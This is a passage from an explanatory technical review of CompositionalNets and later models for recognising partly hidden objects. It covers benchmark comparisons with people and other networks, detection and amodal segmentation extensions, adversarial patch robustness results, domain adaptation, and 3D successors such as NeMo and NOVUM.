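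Kassaw and colleagues also asked 20 people to classify images from a subset of 552, which left out small and blurry pictures. Each person saw 200 images and picked the class through a series of menus, starting with broad questions such as whether there was an animal. The researchers discarded the results of the two people who did worst relative to others on the same images. With over half of the object hidden, the remaining people scored 80.0%. The best Swin, trained on blends of two images (a method called Mixup), scored 77.2%, VGG-16 55.4% and the CompositionalNet 44.0%. Only 184 images had that much hidden, so the gap between people and Swin is about five images. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues found a much larger gap of 30 points between people and VGG-16 on vehicles.

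People had a larger advantage over Swin when the occluder was full of holes. In a further test with five new participants, Kassaw and colleagues covered objects with artificial grids and slanted lines. At the highest level of occlusion, the gap between people and Swin was about nine points larger than with solid boxes. In another test, dots of four pixels or fewer reduced Swin's performance more, relative to people's, than larger squares that hid the same share of the picture. Swin first cuts an image into patches of about four pixels square, so it may be able to ignore a large occluder that fills whole patches, while a fine mesh covers part of nearly every patch.

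### Why did it come last?

Kassaw and colleagues suspect that the main reason is the greater variety of scenes and classes in their benchmark. The classes support this. They include cats, dogs, fish and parrots, but not "boat" or "vehicle", which the researchers removed because too few of the images showed them whole. So the test left out much of what the model was designed for. A car seen from the side always has its wheels in about the same places, but a cat may be curled up, stretched out or mid-jump, and a handful of spatial templates can't cover all those poses. This limitation would also explain why the CompositionalNet trailed on whole objects, where occlusion plays no part.

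The backbone is a less convincing explanation for the model's poor result. Kassaw and colleagues cite the conference version of the model, which used VGG-16, and a ResNeXt version would probably have scored higher. But the choice of backbone cannot explain why the model scored lower than VGG-16 itself.

Poor tuning could explain the deficit, but there is no particular sign of it. The researchers relearned the kernels and templates from whole IRUO objects, adjusted the weights of the two likelihood terms in the loss, and searched for good training settings as they did for the other models. Cropping might have done some harm, since the templates need the object to be centred and the visible part of an animal often isn't. But that would mostly affect partly hidden objects, and the deficit was also present for fully visible ones.

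Kassaw and colleagues also placed boxes, noise, zebra stripes and COCO objects over their unoccluded objects, and the CompositionalNet trailed VGG-16 with every one of them, so the change from pasted to real occluders doesn't explain the ranking either. The 14 configurations ranked in much the same order with each type of occluder, though there were some exceptions. For example, ViT, a transformer, did far worse with artificial occluders than with real ones.

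Only a faint trace of the original advantage remained on these classes. When pasted objects hid over half of the target, the CompositionalNet kept 66% of its accuracy on whole objects and VGG-16 kept 64%. With real occluders, the CompositionalNet kept 48% and VGG-16 kept 57%. The compositional head therefore gave at best very slight protection against occlusion, and it lowered general accuracy by much more than this gain.

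Kassaw and colleagues found that the networks that did best on whole objects in the benchmark also did best on partly hidden ones. Using a better network therefore seemed to be the most reliable way to improve recognition under occlusion, though they note that this may not hold beyond the models they tested.

### Occlusion tests in 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly starts from large pretrained transformers. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) compares versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. CNN and transformer versions were about equally accurate on unobstructed vehicles, but the transformers did substantially better when many small occluders were scattered over the picture. This is compatible with the grid results, where Swin did worse than people. Kassaw's doctoral dissertation, *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of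 Partial Object Occlusion* (2025), treats scattered occlusion as a remaining weakness of transformers and reduces that weakness by adding a first stage that filters out the occluder.

Explicitly finding the occluder can still help a strong network. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) tested how well DINOv2, a transformer that learned its features from unlabelled images, could distinguish 196 types of car behind pasted-in foliage, smoke or rubble. Foliage and rubble lowered accuracy more than plain grey patches of the same size, and attention maps showed that the network focused on the occluders instead of the car. Even DINOv2's features are therefore far from invariant to occlusion.

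OASIC compares each part of the image with features from unobstructed cars, treats unusual parts as occluders, and paints them grey. Like the occluder model in a CompositionalNet, it does not need to identify the occluder. It also estimates how much of the image is hidden and picks a classifier trained on images with about that much grey. Gijzen and colleagues measured the area under the curve of accuracy against occlusion. OASIC scored 18.5 points higher than a DINOv2 classifier trained on cars behind foliage, and 23.7 points higher than one trained on unobstructed cars.

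OASIC bears on the conjecture about two routes because it finds occluders using DINOv2's own features, which are also good enough to tell 196 cars apart. When foliage covered 20% of the image, the occlusion map ranked a hidden pixel above a visible one 96% of the time. At 80% coverage this fell to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Strong features can therefore also be used to locate an occluder, at least when it is foliage that leaves most of a car visible. Gijzen and colleagues compared OASIC only with other versions of the same DINOv2 classifier, so it is unknown whether it outperforms a CompositionalNet.

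Another approach is to fill in what is missing with diffusion models, which generate images. In *D-Feat Occlusions*, Mallick et al. (2025) used them either to paint over the occluder in the training images or to supply extra features to the classifier. This made both transformers and CNNs more robust to occlusion, on ImageNet pictures with simulated occluders and on a new set with real ones.

Occlusion makes other tasks harder besides naming an object. *PoseBench* (2026) tests how well models retrieve images that show an object in a similar pose. When less than a quarter of the object was visible, DINOv2 lost the least accuracy of the model families tested, excluding one that did badly at every level of occlusion. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) presents a new model that estimates which way an object faces. On PASCAL3D+ images, its estimates were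 within 30 degrees of the correct direction 79.8% of the time at occlusion level L0 and 63.0% at L3. The figure was 20.4% when the researchers instead covered 80% of the box around the object with a single black rectangle.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have mixed results. Tousi (2025) found that they infer hidden parts of objects in a more human-like way than networks trained on images alone. But *Beyond the Visible* (2025) tested 22 of them with questions about occlusion, such as whether a sailboat partly hides a building. Many did no better than chance at telling whether an object was partly hidden, and people did far better. These questions don't measure classification, because a model can recognise a car without being able to tell that a fence is in front of it. The models tested date from August 2025 or earlier.

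*LIBERO-Occ* (2026) tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Most existing models succeeded much less often when the object the robot had to handle was heavily hidden than when it was lightly hidden. Several failed almost completely when the place where the object had to go was hidden.

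## How was the model extended, and what has replaced it?

The CompositionalNet of 2020 can name an object only if it is in the middle of the picture and looks much as it did in the training photographs. Yuille, Kortylewski and their colleagues then addressed these restrictions one at a time. Their later classifiers still compare every position with both an object and a background, but they represent the object with a three-dimensional model instead of flat templates.

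### Finding the object

In a street scene, a detector has to draw a box around the car as well as name it. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2015, first runs a region proposal network, which suggests boxes that might contain an object, and then classifies the contents of each box. The simplest way to build a detector from a CompositionalNet is to use it as the classifier. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the score on fully visible vehicles dropped from 98.0% to 74.2%. The proposed boxes were good enough for VGG-16, the usual classifier, but not for the CompositionalNet's templates, which need the object in the centre.

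So they dropped the proposals. Their detector slides each template over the feature map and computes, for every position, how probable the features would be if a car were centred there. Peaks in the resulting map are candidate centres. Other templates describe the features that usually surround two opposite corners of a car's box, and the detector draws the box between the most likely positions for those corners. If a fence hides the front bumper, the detector can still estimate where the front corner should be from a visible wheel and windscreen.

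The surroundings caused another problem. Most aeroplanes in the training photographs have blue sky around them, so the aeroplane template includes sky. A detector for mostly hidden aeroplanes needs a low threshold, and an empty patch of sky may then be enough to pass it. Wang and colleagues therefore split each template into an object part and a context part:

p(f<sub>i</sub> | y) = ω p(f<sub>i</sub> | context of y) + (1 − ω) p(f<sub>i</sub> | object y)

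To separate the two in training, they clustered features from outside the objects' boxes and treated any feature that closely resembled a cluster as context. The weight ω is fixed before testing. The model is equivalent to the original CompositionalNet when ω is 0.5, and it ignores the context when ω is 0.

The table gives their results in per cent. In the most occluded synthetic images, pasted objects hide 60–80% of the vehicle and 40–60% of its surroundings. The real images come from MS-COCO.

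| Detector | Synthetic set, nothing hidden | Synthetic set, most occluded | Real images, most occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 98.0 | 27.0 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained with CutOut | 97.4 | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained with pasted occluders | – | – | 45.6 |
| CompositionalNet, region proposals, ω = 0.5 | 74.2 | 46.9 | – |
| CompositionalNet, corner voting, ω = 0.5 | 91.7 | 59.8 | – |
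| CompositionalNet, corner voting, ω = 0.2 | 92.6 | 68.2 | 59.6 |
| CompositionalNet, corner voting, ω = 0 | 94.0 | 66.8 | 54.4 |

Wang and colleagues call this score average precision, but they counted only the top-scoring box in each image. That box was correct if it had the right class and overlapped the true box by more than 50% (the area the boxes share, divided by the area they cover together). False alarms elsewhere in the image didn't lower the score, so the figures aren't comparable with ordinary detection benchmarks. This is a limitation because false alarms in empty sky were one reason for separating out the context.

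Every step of the design helped on the most occluded synthetic images. Using the CompositionalNet as the classifier added about 20 points, corner voting added another 13, and reducing ω from 0.5 to 0.2 added another 8. Ignoring context altogether worked better on the least occluded real images (91.8% against 88.7%) but five points worse on the most occluded ones. A little context, such as the sky around an aeroplane, seems to help when hardly any of the object is visible.

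Training on occluded pictures closes much of the gap, as it did in classification. It raised Faster R-CNN's score by 21 points on the most occluded real images, but the CompositionalNet still scored 14 points higher.

### Outlining the hidden part

An occlusion map shows where the fence is, but not where the car continues behind it. Working that out is part of amodal segmentation, which means outlining the whole object, including the parts the camera cannot see. The model by Sun and colleagues does this by classifying each position as car or background, and as visible or hidden. The full outline encloses every position classified as car, whether visible or hidden.

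To answer the first question, each template gets a shape prior, a map of how likely each position is to be part of the object. Where a fence hides the object, the image features describe the fence, so the model has to rely mostly on the prior. It learns these priors from whole objects with only boxes and class labels, so nobody has to trace outlines. When Sun and colleagues removed the priors, the average overlap between predicted and true outlines fell from 66.5% to 59.5%. Learning the priors from hand-traced outlines instead raised the overlap from 66.5% to only 69.4%.

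They compared the model with PCNet-M, which does train on outlines, on vehicles from KINS, a set of street scenes. PCNet-M did better on fully visible vehicles, with 75.3% overlap against 69.9%. When 60–90% of the vehicle was hidden, PCNet-M fell to 33.5% and the new model to 47.3%. The claim that the new model beats methods with more supervision under heavy occlusion has weaker support on synthetic images. There PCNet-M, which also received the occluder's true outline, did better at every occlusion level except the heaviest, where it scored 0.7 points lower.

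Sun and colleagues pointed out that modeling people and animals would require a very large number of two-dimensional shape priors, and they expected three-dimensional ones to be more efficient.

### Occluders designed to mislead

An adversarial patch is an occluder designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, tested CompositionalNets against two automated attacks that choose the look and position of the patch. The attacks could query a classifier but had no access to its parameters, so the results don't cover an attacker who has that access.

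When one patch could cover up to a tenth of a PASCAL3D+ picture, the first attack overturned 91.6% of VGG-16's correct answers and 7.8% of the CompositionalNet's. Training VGG-16 on pictures with patches reduced its figure to 34.2%, while the CompositionalNet was trained without them. The second attack was more effective against all three models, overturning 99.6% of the correct answers from the standard VGG-16, 75.4% from the patch-trained VGG-16 and 18.0% from the CompositionalNet. When the patch could cover up to half the picture, the first attack succeeded against the CompositionalNet 71.8% of the time.

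The CompositionalNet did much worse on German traffic signs, classifying only 61.7% correctly even without patches, compared with 95.2% for VGG-16. Speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, but the kernels were generic and shared by several speed limits. Cosgrove and colleagues retrained the backbone so that the features at a single position could predict the class. This produced separate kernels for signs such as "30" and "70" and raised accuracy to 75.9%. Using VGG-16 first, with the CompositionalNet as backup, raised it to 93.0%.

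Both remedies made the attacks more successful. The first attack overturned 23.7% of the original CompositionalNet's correct answers, 40.6% after retraining, and 64.4% with VGG-16 in front. These rates exclude signs that the model got wrong before the attack. If those are also counted as failures, the original model correctly classifies about 47% of signs under attack, the retrained one 45%, the combination 33%, and VGG-16 trained with patches 19%. The retraining therefore improved accuracy on ordinary signs but not on attacked ones.

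### Snow, strange shapes and other changes

Besides occlusion, a photograph can differ from the training data in pose, shape, texture, context or weather, and the OOD-CV benchmark tests each of these separately. In *OOD-CV-v2*, which adds occlusion, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe finding pictures with searches such as "car+hotdog" and discarding those that were unusual in more than one way. They found that strong data augmentation helped only slightly on such pictures and sometimes hurt, and that transformers were not noticeably more robust than CNNs.

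Kaushik and colleagues report that CompositionalNets "degrade badly" under changes of this kind. On PASCAL3D+ pictures with artificial snow and nothing hidden, a CompositionalNet's accuracy was 52.9%, and an elastic distortion reduced it to 26.8%. The occluder model may lower accuracy further, since it can mistake a snow-covered wheel that no longer resembles the wheel kernel for an object in front of the car.

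Their remedy relies on the fact that snow changes the look of a wheel but not its place on the car. It also relies on kernels needing no labels, so the model can learn them from unlabelled photographs taken in the new conditions. Some kernels, perhaps those for licence plates, hardly differ between the two sets of photographs, while others have no counterpart. The method starts with the old kernels and moves each one part of the way towards the new features:

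μ<sub>k</sub> = ψ<sub>k</sub> e<sub>k</sub> + (1 − ψ<sub>k</sub>) μ<sub>k</sub><sup>old</sup>

Here e<sub>k</sub> is the average of the new features that belong to kernel *k*, and ψ<sub>k</sub> controls how far the kernel moves. Kaushik and colleagues call the result a transitional dictionary. They then use the transitional kernels to relearn the spatial templates from the original labelled photographs. Because these kernels also fit the new photographs, the templates work on those too. Finally, the model classifies the unlabelled photographs, and its predictions are used as provisional labels to refine the templates.

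In one test with artificial snow, the new kernels and templates raised accuracy from 52.9% to 78.1%, and the provisional labels raised it to 88.5%. On OOD-CV as a whole, the method scored 85.0%, against 72.0% for the original CompositionalNet. When pasted objects also hid 60–80% of the target, the method scored 50.1% and the original 41.5%. The lead over other adaptation methods was small. One of them, CST, scored 84.0% and 47.7% on the same two tests, helped by a backbone trained on ImageNet.

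However, this approach needs photographs from the conditions in which the classifier will work. A designer can collect pictures of cars in snow before winter testing, but can't collect pictures of a change that nobody has foreseen.

### From flat templates to 3D objects

A CompositionalNet covers the viewpoints of a car with four flat templates, each learned separately. A single 3D model can cover them all, because turning it shows where every part should appear. *NeMo* (Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2021) applied this to pose estimation, the task of working out which way an object faces. It stores a feature vector at each point on the surface of a 3D shape. It projects the shape into a feature map from a trial viewpoint, compares this with the photograph's feature map, and adjusts the viewpoint step by step to improve the match.

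At each position, NeMo uses either the object model or a background model, whichever fits the features better, as a CompositionalNet does. It models the features with Gaussian rather than vMF distributions. It also trains the backbone to give different parts different features, so that a front tyre doesn't match a rear one.

NeMo's lead under occlusion depended on the shape used to represent the object. At L3, NeMo with a detailed mesh came within 30 degrees of the true pose for 41.3% of objects, slightly less often than a ResNet50 trained separately for each class (43.1%). Replacing the meshes with simple boxes raised NeMo's figure to 47.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that simplifying the detailed meshes had removed important parts. Switching off the competition with the background lowered the 47.1% to 44.4%, while replacing the specially trained features with ordinary ImageNet ones lowered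 it to 26.9%, so most of the robustness came from the features.

Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NOVUM*, turned the approach into a classifier. Each class has a box-shaped object with about 1,100 small 3D blobs on its surface, and each blob carries a feature vector. vMF distributions return here, and all classes share one backbone. Training pulls the image features towards those of the matching blob, and away from other classes, distant parts of the same object and the background. The score for class *y* is

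S<sub>y</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> max { max<sub>k</sub> f<sub>i</sub> · C<sub>k,y</sub>, max<sub>n</sub> f<sub>i</sub> · β<sub>n</sub> }

where the C<sub>k,y</sub> are the blob features of the class and the β<sub>n</sub> are background features. A position where the background fits better than any class adds the same amount to every score.

This formula does not depend on where a part is, so a wheel on the roof would count as much as a wheel on the road. NOVUM uses the 3D layout only in training and to estimate pose. It therefore lacks the spatial check that was central to the CompositionalNet, but an off-centre object no longer has to line up with a template. The table gives classification accuracy in per cent. The occluded images have objects pasted over the background too.

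| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.3 | 93.8 | 77.8 | 45.2 | 51.4 |
| Swin-T | 99.4 | 93.6 | 77.5 | 46.2 | 64.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 99.4 | 95.3 | 81.3 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| NOVUM | 99.5 | 97.2 | 88.3 | 59.2 | 85.2 |

NOVUM leads by eight points at L3 and by 21 points on OOD-CV, where it scores about the same as the transitional dictionary without having seen any of the new conditions. In the L3 comparison, the rival networks trained with shifted, rotated and flipped images, but again not with pasted occluders, which had brought ResNeXt level with the CompositionalNet in the 2020 tests. The table also doesn't include a CompositionalNet, and the 2020 scores aren't directly comparable because they come from a different set of classes and images.

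It is also unclear how much the third dimension contributes. Replacing the box with a sphere gave practically the same accuracy at L3, 59.0%. With only one feature vector per class, accuracy fell to 44.0%, which Jesslen and colleagues take as evidence that geometry matters in training. But that change also removes over a thousand distinct part features, and a flat model with as many features might do nearly as well. The background features had a clearer effect, since accuracy at L3 was 53.0% without them in training.

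NeMo and NOVUM need a 3D pose label for every training photograph, but a CompositionalNet does not. Zhao and colleagues report that annotating OOD-CV-v2 took about 15 minutes per image, including the boxes and poses. NOVUM classifies an image in about 0.01 seconds and estimates the pose in 0.21 seconds, while NeMo took about eight seconds to estimate the pose.

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAVE, a classifier that Kortylewski developed without Yuille to make NOVUM easier to interpret. CAVE groups the features on each 3D object into a small set of "concepts", such as a region around a bicycle's wheel, and classifies with those alone. This brings back something like the CompositionalNet's dictionary of parts, except that each class has its own. The simplification reduced accuracy only slightly on whole objects, where CAVE scored 99.4%, but more at L3,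 where it scored 54.7%.

That was still the best L3 result among the interpretable classifiers that Pham and colleagues tested. On OOD-CV, however, CAVE scored 81.4%, below the 83.6% of a label-free concept bottleneck model, which classifies using concepts that a language model proposed. That model scored only 40.9% at L3, so robustness to strange textures and weather evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to occlusion.

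### Learning pose without labels

CAVE still needs pose labels, though Pham and colleagues suggest that existing pose estimators could supply them. Kortylewski has meanwhile worked with other groups on ways to avoid needing these labels. UOP3D and Common3D learned from videos in which the camera circles an object, but they needed a separate model for each category. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) uses one model for all categories, trained on about 160,000 such videos.

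Software can recover how the camera moved in each video, but not which side of the object is the front. The 2026 model learns this by matching every pixel of every object to a point on the same plain cube. It rotates each video's coordinates to agree with its current matches, uses the rotated coordinates as new training targets, and repeats. Since similar parts have similar features, the fronts of different cars gradually move to the same face of the cube. Training requires several views from each video. With one view instead of four, it collapsed, and the share of PASCAL3D+ estimates within 30 degrees fell from 79.8% to 28.0%.

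In the newer model, object and occluder no longer compete. Instead, the network predicts which pixels belong to the object, and a standard fitting procedure discards matches that disagree with the rest. NeMo, which was trained on pose labels, did better on whole objects, and its best version came within 30 degrees of the true pose for 86.7% of them. The comparison is loose because the 2026 scoring makes allowances for symmetrical objects. The newer model builds on DINOv3, a large pretrained transformer, and its training included random patches covering 5–30% of the picture. Its accuracy still drops sharply once more than about half of the object is hidden. It also assumes rigid objects, so it does not yet address the cats and dogs that the CompositionalNet failed on in the independent test.
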